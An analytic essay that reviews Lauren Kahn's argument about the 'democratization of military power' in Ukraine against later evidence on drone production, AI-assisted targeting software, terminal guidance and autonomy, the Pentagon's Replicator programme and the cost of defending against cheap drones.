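# Lauren Kahn on the Ukraine war as a proving ground for military technology

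## Lauren Kahn and her 2022 essay on Ukraine

Lauren Kahn is an American analyst who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence and other new technology. In August 2022, six months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she published the essay "How Ukraine Is Remaking War" in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. She argued that cheap drones, commercial satellite data and simple software had allowed civilians and companies to join the fight against a much larger army. She called this trend "the democratization of military power" and argued that it would change how other countries wage war.

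Kahn was then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank that publishes the journal. *Lauren Kahn*, her staff profile at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists a degree in international relations and a master's in computer and information technology. CSET later lent her to the Pentagon, where, according to her biography on the research site LLRX, she advised the policy office on emerging capabilities and worked on national and international policies for AI and autonomy. She has since returned to CSET as a senior research analyst. She wrote several of her later pieces with Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who has also held a senior post in the Pentagon's policy office.

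### The war and its drones in August 2022

When the essay appeared, Ukraine had survived the invasion but not yet reversed it. Russian columns had failed to take Kyiv in the spring and had withdrawn from the north. *The Big Three Revisited*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes the fighting in the east as grinding attrition. Ukraine's counteroffensives of August and September were only beginning, and it did not win back half of the territory Russia had seized in its first assault until the fall, according to Responsible Statecraft. So the "surprising success" that Kahn set out to explain was mostly in defence.

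The word "drone" covers several different machines. The biggest in the early fighting were military aircraft such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which dropped guided bombs on the columns heading for Kyiv. Soldiers also flew small shop-bought quadcopters, especially the Mavic from the Chinese company DJI, to see behind the enemy's front. A loitering munition waits in the air over an area until its operator finds a target, then dives into it. A one-way attack drone flies straight into its target and destroys itself. The best-known example is Iran's Shahed-136. In an April 2026 article that Asia Times republished, Horowitz and Kahn put its price at $20,000 to $50,000, compared with $2 million for an American Tomahawk cruise missile. They also count short-range first-person-view (FPV) drones as one-way attack drones. These are small machines that a pilot in video goggles steers through the drone's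 own camera. Some cost a few hundred dollars to build from parts sold online.

Kahn was generalizing from quadcopters and loitering munitions, before Shaheds and FPVs, the two weapons that now do most of the damage, had arrived. *Mapping the MilTech War*, written for the French think tank Ifri by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), says that Russia began sending Shaheds in large numbers in late 2022 and that FPV strikes spread from early 2023.

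### The argument of the essay

In her opening paragraphs, which HotAir's *How Ukraine is remaking war* (2022) reprinted, Kahn gives considerable weight to other explanations, listing Russia's incompetent logistics, its failure to win control of the air early on, the low morale of its troops, Western support and the tenacity of Ukrainian soldiers. But she thinks these leave out Ukraine's technical skill. Her examples are loitering munitions, commercial drones that Ukrainians had modified to destroy troops and equipment, commercial satellite data that showed Russian movements in near real time, and AI software that helped artillery find and hit targets.

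Kahn's central point is that Ukraine's tools were powerful because they were convenient. She writes that they were cheap and simple, and no fancier than Russia's. Soldiers with little training can use a weapon that is easy to operate, and so can civilians. Citizens, private companies and civilian institutions can therefore all help in the fighting, alongside armies and states. Kahn then generalizes from Ukraine to how other countries will conduct their wars.

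In a passage that Democracy Digest quoted, Kahn cites a precedent from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian author of *On War*. He described how Austria and Prussia prepared to fight France's army in the French Revolutionary Wars and found themselves fighting its whole population. Modern tools, Kahn writes, "can disperse military power among millions of people". The comparison implies that mass participation in war is old. It is also awkward, because France's advantage shrank as its enemies adopted its methods. After its defeats, Prussia reformed its army from 1806 onwards, and by 1813 it was raising a popular militia of its own.

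"Democratization" can mean that more kinds of people take part in a war, or that more armies and armed groups can afford accurate weapons. In 2022 Kahn mostly used it in the first sense. In the 2026 article she and Horowitz write that technology has "democratized" the ability of militaries and militant groups to strike accurately, and that sentence doesn't mention civilians. I consider this a different claim, and the evidence since 2022 fits it better.

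### From donations to state contracts

Kahn described a real civilian effort. *The successes and failures of the Ukrainian drone industry*, by Martins, describes how volunteers such as those of Aerorozvidka, a group founded by IT enthusiasts, had fitted DJI quadcopters with thermal cameras and grenades and paid for the work with online donations. The method spread after February 2022, and charities raised money, bought drones and passed them to units. One fund, Dzyga's Paw, has supported more than a hundred units, according to a 2024 article in Asia Times, and volunteers streamed drone video to commanders over Google Meet. The article quotes a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel, Pavlo Kurylenko: "We're only holding back the Russians with crowdfunded drones."

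Her point about light training holds up less well, because FPV drones, unlike quadcopters, are not easy to fly. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security, found that FPV pilots must be very skilled to hit the vulnerable parts of an armoured vehicle. Horowitz and Kahn themselves now say that these drones need skilled operators. Civilians adapted to this too, and Kostiuk and colleagues credit Ukrainian charities with technical training for hundreds of thousands of personnel.

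Meanwhile, weapons purchasing shifted from volunteers towards the state. *Volunteers responsible for up to 10% of weapons purchased for Ukrainian troops* (Hubina, 2025) cites an interview in which the head of the manufacturers' council said that some private arms makers got half their sales through volunteers early in the war. By May 2025, he put the volunteers' share of defence procurement at about 10 percent. According to the defence minister's figures in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025), the army expected 3 million FPV drones that year, and 2.4 million of them came through the ministry's procurement agency.

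Donations could hardly have paid for the growth in output. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024, according to OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre, which also reports a record 775 billion hryvnias (about $18.5 billion) in the 2025 state budget for domestically made drones. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, estimate 4 million for 2025. In June 2026 they expected 5 to 6 million for the year, which now looks low. In July President Zelensky spoke of 10 million a year and a target of 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026) in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. In November RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gave 8 to 9 million for FPVs alone. These figures mix output, capacity and orders, and most come from officials with an interest in large numbers,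 but production is clearly rising. Deliveries to the procurement agency in 2026 were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, according to the ministry figures in Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*.

A lack of public money limits Ukraine's arms production. Kostiuk and colleagues write that the government can afford only about a third of what the country's arms industry could make. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) also names procurement financing as the constraint on total defence output in 2025, though the drone sector grew by 137 percent that year.

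Units still get and change their weapons partly as they did in the volunteer phase. Front-line units pick what they want through an online marketplace, and the state pays. Mukhina (2026) reported for the news site Euromaidan Press that they had ordered more than $2 billion worth by November 2026. Snake Island Institute's *Def Tech by the Numbers* (2026) notes that units also do a significant share of the prototyping themselves, and soldiers told LB.ua (2025) that they still spend their own money on state-issued drones. Kahn's French comparison arguably suits this arrangement better than it suited 2022, because the French state created the mass army of 1793 by decree and organized the citizens who filled it.

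### Why Russia could copy

Both sides can buy commercial quadcopters. CNAS argued that drones had given neither army a decisive edge mainly because so much of the technology is commercial, so an idea that works reaches the enemy quickly. Ukrainians pioneered the use of racing drones as FPV weapons, but by the summer of 2023 Russian troops were flying their own against Ukraine's counteroffensive. Russian volunteer networks also bought, modified and built drones for soldiers, much as Ukrainian ones did.

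Copying was also uneven. Russia could imitate cheap Ukrainian drones faster than Ukraine could match Russia's purpose-built military ones, such as the Orlan-10 surveillance aircraft, because those depend on parts and skills that aren't sold online. When both sides had the same idea, the one with more industrial capacity could make more use of it. Kostiuk and colleagues give the example of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and the video with no radio signal to jam. Ukraine experimented with them from 2022 but struggled to make them in quantity. Russia saw the technology and expanded production from November 2024. By July 2025, soldiers near the town of Pokrovsk were reporting that Russian drones hit two or three vehicles a day on one supply road, forcing them to carry supplies in on foot, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone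 Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*.

Russia and Ukraine have both relied on Chinese chips, magnets, motors and batteries. A Ukrainian reconnaissance commander quoted in the 2024 Asia Times article complained that Russia bought directly from China while Ukraine had to order through Europe. RUSI (2025), the London defence institute, thought NATO governments were highly unlikely to match the scale of China–Russia cooperation on small drones merely by letting army units do their own buying. Horowitz and colleagues write that nearly all of Ukraine's drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, compared with about 38 percent by 2025.

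Private companies are awkward allies for similar reasons, and they can limit the help they give. Russia put Starlink, the American satellite internet service, on its long-range drones until Ukraine managed to restrict that use in February 2026. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that speed limits on the related Starshield service disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Shaheds in November 2026.

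Despite this, drones have still left Ukraine better off. Cheap long-range drones added to the bombers and cruise missiles Russia already had, but CNAS judged that without such drones Ukraine would have had no means of striking deep inside Russia and Crimea, so the weaker side can gain more from a weapon that both sides own.

### Evolution or revolution

Military historians reserve the phrase "revolution in military affairs" for changes that go beyond new equipment and alter how armies organize and fight. CNAS concluded in February 2024 that drones in Ukraine had not caused such a revolution. Humans still piloted most of them, few were part of a broad network, and their small size kept their effects local. Drones mattered most for finding targets, while massed artillery still had the most influence on results. The study relies largely on secondary sources and covers the war only up to August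 2023, when FPV drones had been in use for only months.

Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, argues that the threshold has now been crossed. He was Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020 and wants NATO to learn from his country, which may influence his view. His test is whether established ways of fighting no longer produce the results commanders expect. Control of the air used to mean that ground troops could move. In Ukraine, he writes, an army may keep enemy jets out of the upper air and still face swarms of small drones a few hundred metres up. Troops who gather for an attack draw fire before they meet the enemy, so Russia now sends forward a few soldiers at a time instead of large formations. Other drones reach 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front, so the point about local effects no longer holds.

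The casualty figures support him, at least on scale. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10 percent of losses in 2022 and 70 to 80 percent by 2025. Zagorodnyuk puts the share at over 80 percent, and Horowitz and Kahn gave 60 to 70 percent for short-range attack drones in April 2026. The exact numbers are uncertain (the Ifri estimate cites an interview with a drone platoon commander), but by any of these estimates the war is very different from the one CNAS studied.

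These accounts do not settle why movement has become so hard. Kostiuk and colleagues attribute the drone war partly to the weakness of both air forces, and they warn against treating drones as a replacement for traditional airpower. A military that could destroy launch sites and supply depots from the air might face fewer drones. Zagorodnyuk responds by citing Iran, whose cheap drones got through to American bases and Gulf infrastructure in 2026 despite advanced air defences. That is good evidence about the cost of defending against long-range drones, but it offers little evidence about whether FPVs would pin down an army with strong air support, because the war with Iran had no comparable ground front.

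The disagreement is also partly about what a revolution must achieve. CNAS treated the lack of a decisive advantage as evidence against a revolution, whereas Zagorodnyuk requires only that armies which ignore the change become uncompetitive. Two armies can both adapt and still be deadlocked. The gains that Horowitz and colleagues attribute largely to drones were modest, at seventy-eight square miles over five days in February 2026. By his own criterion, Zagorodnyuk has the better case for the front in Ukraine, but a weaker one for wars in general. CNAS allowed that its verdict might change if drones became more autonomous and better connected to other weapons. The connections have improved a great deal since then, but Zagorodnyuk concedes that much of the intelligence in drone warfare is still human.

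## Targeting software and autonomy in the war

In the opening of her 2022 essay, as reprinted by HotAir, Kahn writes that Ukraine combined AI with satellite imagery to create software that helps artillery "locate, aim, and destroy targets". She also writes that Ukraine's loitering munitions waited for an operator to locate a target. In both descriptions, a person directs the weapon and chooses what to attack. Armed forces would call the artillery software a decision-support system, because it gathers and ranks information, or proposes targets, for a person who decides.

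### From a sighting to a shell

The targeting chain starts with sensors. Satellites from companies such as Maxar and Planet Labs photograph wide areas, while high-altitude reconnaissance drones and low-flying quadcopters give closer views. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington describes these layers in the center's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A network of microphones called Zvook detects low-flying drones and missiles, using a trained model to distinguish their engine sounds from those of cars, birds and people. Another program, Griselda, transcribes and searches intercepted Russian conversations. Its founder told Bondar that it cuts human labour by 99 percent.

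All of this has to be collected in one system, which for most of the army is Delta. The volunteers of Aerorozvidka began it in 2016 as a shared digital map, and the Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023. Bondar described its parts in an earlier CSIS paper, *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's name for its plan to connect every sensor and weapon). Most are ordinary software. The map shows each reported object with a classification, a picture and the source of the report. A scheduling tool that looks like an Excel spreadsheet keeps drone crews from jamming one another, and other applications stream video or carry messages.

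Machine learning is used mainly in Avengers, the ministry's platform for recognizing objects in video. In September 2024 the ministry said it was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, or roughly 50,000 a month. Soldiers were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to the map each month. The two counts may overlap and don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that people still did most of the marking.

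Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, describe the next step from an underground command post. Coloured frames marked vehicles and troops on the drone video, and one flashed red around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates, and a marker appeared on every nearby unit's map. Within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

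For artillery, someone must also choose a gun. GIS Arta, another Ukrainian program, works like a taxi app, matching a target with the most suitable weapon in the area. Batteries can set up, fire and move off within minutes, according to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*, which also describes the program as basically an application like any other. Kropyva, which first became popular among gunners, sends a marked position to several guns so that they can fire on it together. Neither matching weapons to targets nor calculating a gun's direction and elevation requires machine learning. Once the shells land, a drone crew reports any miss and the gunners correct their aim.

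Reports agree that these systems help Ukrainian forces attack much faster. The Asia Business Daily's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program* cites a May 2022 report in The Times that GIS Arta had cut the time between receiving a location and attacking it from 20 minutes to one or two. Cooper, in *….and now something entirely different…*, credits Kropyva with cutting the time to engage an unplanned target by two-thirds, to one minute. A NATO official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”* said that Ukrainians could prepare a German-made howitzer to fire in 50 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for German and Dutch forces. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the time between reporting a position and firing the first rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five.

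These figures probably cover different parts of the chain, with the fastest ones recorded in favorable conditions. Otherwise, gunners would have become slower, going from a minute or two in 2022 to three to five minutes in 2026. The figures come from users and officials, and none of them measures whether the shells landed closer to the target.

Kahn was right that software made Ukrainian artillery quicker, but she gave AI too much credit. Before Delta, drone intelligence reached the guns through a series of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. A shared map removes most of that delay without any AI. The ministry's recognition models were also still at an early stage when she wrote. The Avengers team first trained them on footage from fixed cameras along major roads, then had to change its approach when the Russians left the north and drone video became the main source. Satellite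 images were one of many inputs.

AI has since taken on more of the work. When Defence Minister Denys Shmyhal ordered every level of the armed forces to use Delta, Janes quoted him as saying that an AI component helps identify Russian equipment in real time. In August 2026, Méheut and Konovalova reported that Ukraine's newest addition, a chatbot called SPECTR that answers commanders' questions, had not yet reached commanders for testing.

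### The stages of autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which a system carries out a task without a person directing it, so a drone may do one task autonomously and need a person to direct it in another. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an "autonomous weapon system" as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Bondar found that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" more loosely, for any unmanned machine. In December 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely.

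The most mature stage is navigation without GPS. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide, often on routes with more than a thousand waypoints. An industry representative told Bondar that some of these drones navigate by comparing camera images with satellite and terrain data stored on board. The Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian refineries, flies parts of its route this way. When Bondar wrote, its final approach was still mostly manual.

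Final guidance covers the last few hundred metres. A pilot marks a target, and the drone's computer tracks it and steers towards it without having to identify what kind of object it is.

Target recognition can help a pilot notice a target or let a drone find one alone. Bondar reports an average recognition range of about 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. But in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's drone forces says that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that pilots could spot. The Russians also put paint and tyres on parked aircraft, which may confuse a model trained on clean aircraft. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems makes such models, says that his can identify Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. He demonstrated it on images on his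 computer, which is easier than identifying targets from a drone flying over a smoky field.

Target selection means deciding which recognized objects to attack. Software can rank them, and Bondar expected tools that would propose priorities to commanders, but she found that people still decided whether to attack. Coordination among drones was further off. By the end of 2024, Ukraine had run small experiments but hadn't fielded swarms that communicate, make decisions and adapt together.

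### One attack, with and without final guidance

Suppose a Russian truck carries a jammer that blocks radio signals within 300 metres, the upper end of the range Bondar gives for these portable devices. An FPV drone approaches at 20 metres a second while the truck drives across its path at 10. (The speeds are illustrative.)

Without final guidance, the pilot loses control when the drone enters the jammed area, about 15 seconds before impact. The truck can travel 150 metres in that time, so even a perfectly aimed drone will probably miss. Even before the jamming, the signal can lag by two or three seconds, so the truck may be 20 or 30 metres further on than it looks to the pilot. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

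With final guidance, the pilot finds the truck from 500 metres away and has about 10 seconds to lock on before the jamming starts. In a module that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed Bondar, the pilot flips one switch to put a red square around the target and hand control to the software. One algorithm tracks the truck as it moves and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The drone no longer needs the radio link by the time it drops, as before.

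The pilot has to lock on before the jamming begins, but from far away the truck may be only a few pixels across, which makes the lock unreliable. A stronger jammer means the pilot must lock on from farther away, so the drone needs a better camera or better software. Some systems can partly cope with jamming that begins before the pilot has found a target. The widely used VGI-9 can hold the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming and the pilot can resume the search.

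A person still chose the truck as the target, but if the drone has lost its link, that person can't call off the attack when a civilian car pulls alongside. Bondar says operators can override autonomous functions, but they can do this only while the drone is in contact.

### How much final guidance helps

Bondar's study is the fullest public account of these systems up to about the end of 2024. She interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and examined 11 cases, most of them particular products. Frontline operators told her that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones had a success rate of only 10 to 15 percent. She writes that autonomous navigation, including final guidance, raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, and that interviewees from several military organizations and companies agreed on those figures.

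Raising the success rate from 12 to 75 percent would cut the average number of drones an army needs per hit from about eight to one or two. Bondar's interviewees gave almost exactly those numbers, though their figures may just be the same estimate in another form.

The figure of 70 to 80 percent is best treated as an upper estimate, because some of the people who supplied it sell the equipment and nobody had compared guided and unguided drones against similar targets. The low starting point also reflects average pilots. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time, according to the same interviews, so their hit rate would rise by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. A hit may also disable a tank without destroying it, because the software usually strikes within what operators call a "reasonable radius".

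Claims about hitting moving targets are the most doubtful. The makers of VGI-9 and a similar kit, ZIR, told Bondar that their systems could strike vehicles travelling at 80 and 64 kilometres an hour, respectively. Yet Euromaidan Press reported in the war's fourth year that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. These accounts could both be true if a product works on the test range but often fails at the front, or if the best units have equipment that most units lack.

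The claim about training is more modest but probably more important. An instructor told Bondar that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in less than a day. If so, final guidance removes much of the need for skill that made FPVs a poor example of Kahn's point about weapons that soldiers can use with little training.

In 2024, however, few soldiers had this software. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about half a percent of its total drone production. Bondar's overall conclusion, that autonomy was partial and people still made the decision to attack, is about a force in which the large majority of drones had no such software.

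### What was in use by late 2026

Final guidance has since become routine. According to the site Trench Art, it came into large-scale use on FPVs in 2025 and on fixed-wing drones that strike well behind the front in 2026. In late October 2026, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were flying one such drone, The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose computer takes control for the last 500 metres. In a test without explosives or Russian jamming, NPR watched a pilot lock on to an old car that an employee was driving down a dirt road, then let go of the control stick while the drone flew itself to the car. The company's head of testing said that humans select the target.

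Russia has similar weapons. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russian drones increasingly pursue a target on their own after an operator has set it. The people Euromaidan Press interviewed did not quite agree on full autonomy. Stepanenko said that automatic decision-making was still missing, whereas a developer for Ukraine's National Guard thought that both sides already had it and would use it more widely within 18 months. In September 2026, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI still could not fully replace the operator. Fuchs (2026), in *KI am Schlachtfeld*, wrote in mid-November that drones on both sides increasingly fly with AI assistance, which falls short of full autonomy.

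The best-known report of a fully autonomous attack describes a single test. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) relied on a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) identifies him as the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He said that in mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their communications, searched an area and killed Russian soldiers with no human input in the final decision.

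Kyiv has not confirmed the story. It is plausible, since recognition and final guidance both existed by then and a developer could combine them, but it comes from one man in the industry, two years after the event. Even if he is right, a drone that attacks whatever it recognizes in an area is much easier to build than one that reliably distinguishes a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, and an army would need the second kind for everyday use along a crowded front.

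Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person. According to Small Wars Journal, it also prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with the guidance modules that Ukrainian forces buy and use, unless the rule has a narrower meaning. Developers are moving towards software that recognizes people as well as vehicles. The Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall was quietly testing this in 2026, according to a press article that Low (2026) reposted.

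As of late 2026, predictions about autonomy go further than its actual use in the war. Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, expects that by 2027 people will be fully or partly removed from decisions about which targets to engage. According to NPR, President Zelensky has said AI could take the lead in battlefield decisions in 2027 at the earliest.

### Was it the "first real AI war"?

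In a March 2026 NPR interview about the American and Israeli war with Iran, Kahn said that the United States was absorbing lessons from Ukraine, which she called "the first real drone war, the first real AI war that we've seen" (KENW, *How the U.S. is using AI in the war in Iran*). Her idea of military AI was broad, "from boardroom to battlefield", and included maintenance, logistics, combining data and helping drones to navigate. When the host asked whether AI was deciding who lives and who dies, Kahn answered, "Not at this moment, no."

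If an "AI war" is one in which armies depend on AI for common tasks, the description is fair for 2025 and 2026. Ordinary Ukrainian units routinely use machine learning to search video, sort sounds and guide drones through jamming. The description fits 2022 poorly, because the artillery software that impressed Kahn then mostly did mapping and matching. Even in 2024, drones with AI guidance were rare. The war therefore became an AI war in this sense some years after she first wrote about it. If the phrase means that machines choose the targets, the only example is one unconfirmed test, compared with millions of drones controlled by people.

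It is also debatable whether the war in Ukraine is the first AI war. The Israeli military had already called its May 2021 campaign in Gaza that, because software helped analysts find targets. Ukraine is more plausibly the first war in which both sides put AI into cheap weapons and used them in large numbers.

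## What Kahn told the United States to learn

Kahn was advising Washington on military AI before she wrote about Ukraine's drones. In April 2022, two months into the invasion, Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin argued in *A Force for the Future* that AI would change how armed forces recruit, train, deploy and fight. They thought competitors could overtake the United States if it moved too slowly, but that it might build AI systems that cause deadly accidents if it moved too fast. In a passage that the Atlantic Council reproduced, they call moving too slowly the larger risk, but add that AI has to be safe and reliable to be effective.

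They proposed that the armed forces move quickly during incubation, the phase of inventing new technology and experimenting with it. At implementation, when a system goes into real use, the armed forces should slow down and deal thoroughly with safety.

This only works if experiments stay separate from operations. Ukraine can't separate them because its front-line units build and modify weapons while fighting with them. The United States usually can, yet most of Kahn's later advice is about getting weapons into service faster. She may not have changed her mind, because by September 2023 she thought that AI, robotics and autonomy had matured enough for armed forces to integrate them safely, so in her view many drones had already been through the first two phases.

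### Replicator and the early win

She made that judgement in *Scaling the Future* (2023), an article about the Pentagon's Replicator programme. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, had just promised to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to counter China's advantage in numbers. In an interview with the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, Kahn also focused on China, calling its speed in using private technology the greatest threat.

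Replicator's drones were to be "attritable", which is Pentagon jargon for cheap enough to lose. Kahn writes that since the Vietnam War the United States had preferred a few complex weapons to many simple ones, because it could not match Soviet production. The Pentagon calls the complex weapons "exquisite systems". They are highly capable but costly, scarce and slow to replace. An army that spreads the same firepower over many cheap drones loses little when one goes down, and its enemy has to use ammunition on each of them.

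Kahn thought Ukraine had shown that this could work. She was struck by how many drones the Ukrainians could lose without much effect on their ability to fight. She also noted that Russia's Shaheds were easy to shoot down, but that doing so might cost more than it was worth.

Her main practical suggestion was for the Pentagon to pick one system that was ready, fund it and announce it, so that companies and officials would believe in the programme. She had reason to worry that they wouldn't, because the Navy's Task Force 59 had run successful experiments with uncrewed vessels in the Gulf, but the Pentagon had ordered only a fraction of what its suppliers could deliver. Budgets also moved so slowly that technology could be out of date before the money arrived.

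The budget did cause trouble. In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history, Hicks and Sherman (2026) recall that Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. They still secured about $1 billion over two years, partly by moving money from underspent accounts. In May 2024 the Pentagon named one of the first systems it had chosen, and deliveries began within weeks.

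That was close to the early win Kahn had asked for, but the Pentagon kept most of the other systems secret. Naming them would have shown China what to expect and exposed the manufacturers to hackers. Officials argued throughout about how much to disclose, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial firms, wanted to announce more. Kahn's article doesn't discuss these risks of publicity.

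It also makes the result hard to judge. Hicks said in January 2025 that Replicator was on track, and her successors spoke of "enormous strides" that June. Responsible Statecraft later complained that it was still waiting for the promised swarms. Hicks and Sherman are defending their own programme, and their knowledge of it since they left office comes from public sources. Their better evidence is that the new administration kept Replicator going, though it rejected much else from the old one. A new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group absorbed the programme. According to Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone* (2026), the Pentagon planned to spend nearly $55 billion on drones and autonomy under that group in fiscal 2027, compared with about $500 million a year for Replicator.

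### Precise mass

Kahn's next piece on the subject was a July 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs* with Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz. According to CSET's summary, *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* (2025) treated recent Ukrainian and Israeli drone operations as a turning point because they showed the growing power of cheap, AI-enabled systems against traditional military platforms.

The war with Iran gave Horowitz and Kahn a second example. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (March 2026), they wrote that the world had entered an era of "precise mass", Horowitz's term for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons and sensors. Only rich states used to be able to afford many accurate weapons. Commercial manufacturing, satellite navigation and better software have brought the price down, and Iran can now hit a chosen building up to 2,000 kilometres away with a drone that costs about as much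 as a car.

The United States had nothing comparable when the Ukraine war began. *Iran's Drone Advantage* (2026), the other essay Horowitz and Kahn published that month, compares the Shahed with the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that the Pentagon rushed to Ukraine in 2022. The Switchblade could cost $120,000 and flew less than 60 miles, while the Shahed cost around $35,000 and flew roughly 1,000 miles.

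The essay calls for three reforms:

- The Pentagon should put $7.7 billion from the 2025 budget act into precise mass, including cheap cruise missiles and underwater drones. (The figure comes from an analysis that Horowitz co-wrote, which counted the parts of the act that fit the description.)
- It should look everywhere for designs that are ready for mass production, including in Ukraine and among adversaries. To avoid wasting money on bad suppliers, it should test the weapons quickly and rigorously and drop those that perform poorly, while Congress moves funds to companies that can deliver.
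- It should have several companies build the same drone, as American shipyards did with the Liberty cargo ships of the Second World War.

Kahn's third idea is stronger than the essay makes it sound. The essay credits the wartime Liberty ship programme with over 500 ships, but the real total was about 2,700. The idea was also already Pentagon policy. *Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground* (Schauer, 2025) reported an official saying in December 2025 that the new American drone was meant for multiple manufacturers, and made the same comparison with Liberty ships.

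### What the prices leave out

Much of Horowitz and Kahn's case rests on the cost of defence. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and a Shahed drone about $35,000, so a defender who shoots down a Shahed with a Patriot spends about 114 times as much as the attacker.

An Iranian attack with 1,000 Shaheds would cost $35 million. If the defenders shot down 80 percent, which Horowitz and Kahn say Ukraine can often manage, and used one Patriot for each of those 800 kills, the defence would cost $3.2 billion, and 200 drones would still get through. With Coyotes, a cheaper American interceptor at $125,000 a shot, the defence would cost $100 million, about three times as much as the attack instead of ninety. The cost of defence therefore depends heavily on the choice of interceptor, and the 114-to-1 ratio is about the worst case.

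These ratios also leave out what the drone would have hit. One Iranian drone attack killed six American service members, and others destroyed radars. Firing a $4 million missile to prevent such losses is reasonable if nothing cheaper will work. The main problem is that a missile may not be available. By March 2, a few days into the war, the United Arab Emirates had counted 689 drones aimed at it, more than the roughly 600 Patriot interceptors Lockheed made in all of 2025.

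Horowitz and Kahn's comparison with the Tomahawk contains a mistake. *Iran's Drone Advantage* reports that the United States fired some 400 of these missiles "to intercept Iranian drones and projectiles". But Tomahawks strike surface targets and can't intercept drones. If the Pentagon fired 400, it presumably aimed them at targets such as launch sites, weapons stores and air defences.

This weakens the essay's complaint about using expensive weapons to neutralize cheap ones, at least for Tomahawks. A $2 million missile that burns down a warehouse with 100 Shaheds inside destroys $3.5 million worth of drones. But it also makes the essay's next comparison fairer, because the Tomahawk and LUCAS, America's copy of the Shahed, both strike ground targets. The 400 Tomahawks cost about $800 million, which would buy about 23,000 LUCAS drones at $35,000 each.

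But if defenders shoot down 80 percent of the 23,000 drones launched, as in the Ukrainian case, each one that arrives has effectively cost $175,000. The essay puts the Shahed's payload at 110 to 330 pounds, while a Tomahawk's warhead weighs about 1,000. Delivering as much explosive as one Tomahawk would take three to nine arriving Shaheds, or roughly $530,000 to $1.6 million. A Tomahawk costs 57 times as much as a Shahed, but only 1.3 to 4 times as much per pound of explosive delivered, assuming that every Tomahawk gets through.

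This is a rough calculation, and the weight of explosive isn't all that matters. Several small warheads are better than one big one against parked aircraft or fuel tanks, but much worse against a bunker. A raid of cheap drones can also exhaust the defences before better missiles arrive, as Russia's raids do. The drones are probably still better value against soft targets, but by far less than their unit prices suggest.

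Production time is a better argument for simple drones than price. According to the essay, industry delivers only about 100 Tomahawks a year, and the United States fired four years' worth in less than two weeks. The Pentagon has raised its 2026 order from 350 to 1,000, but nobody knows whether the manufacturers can keep up. If a simple drone can do part of the same work and several factories can build it, it's worth having even if it saves no money.

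### LUCAS in the war with Iran

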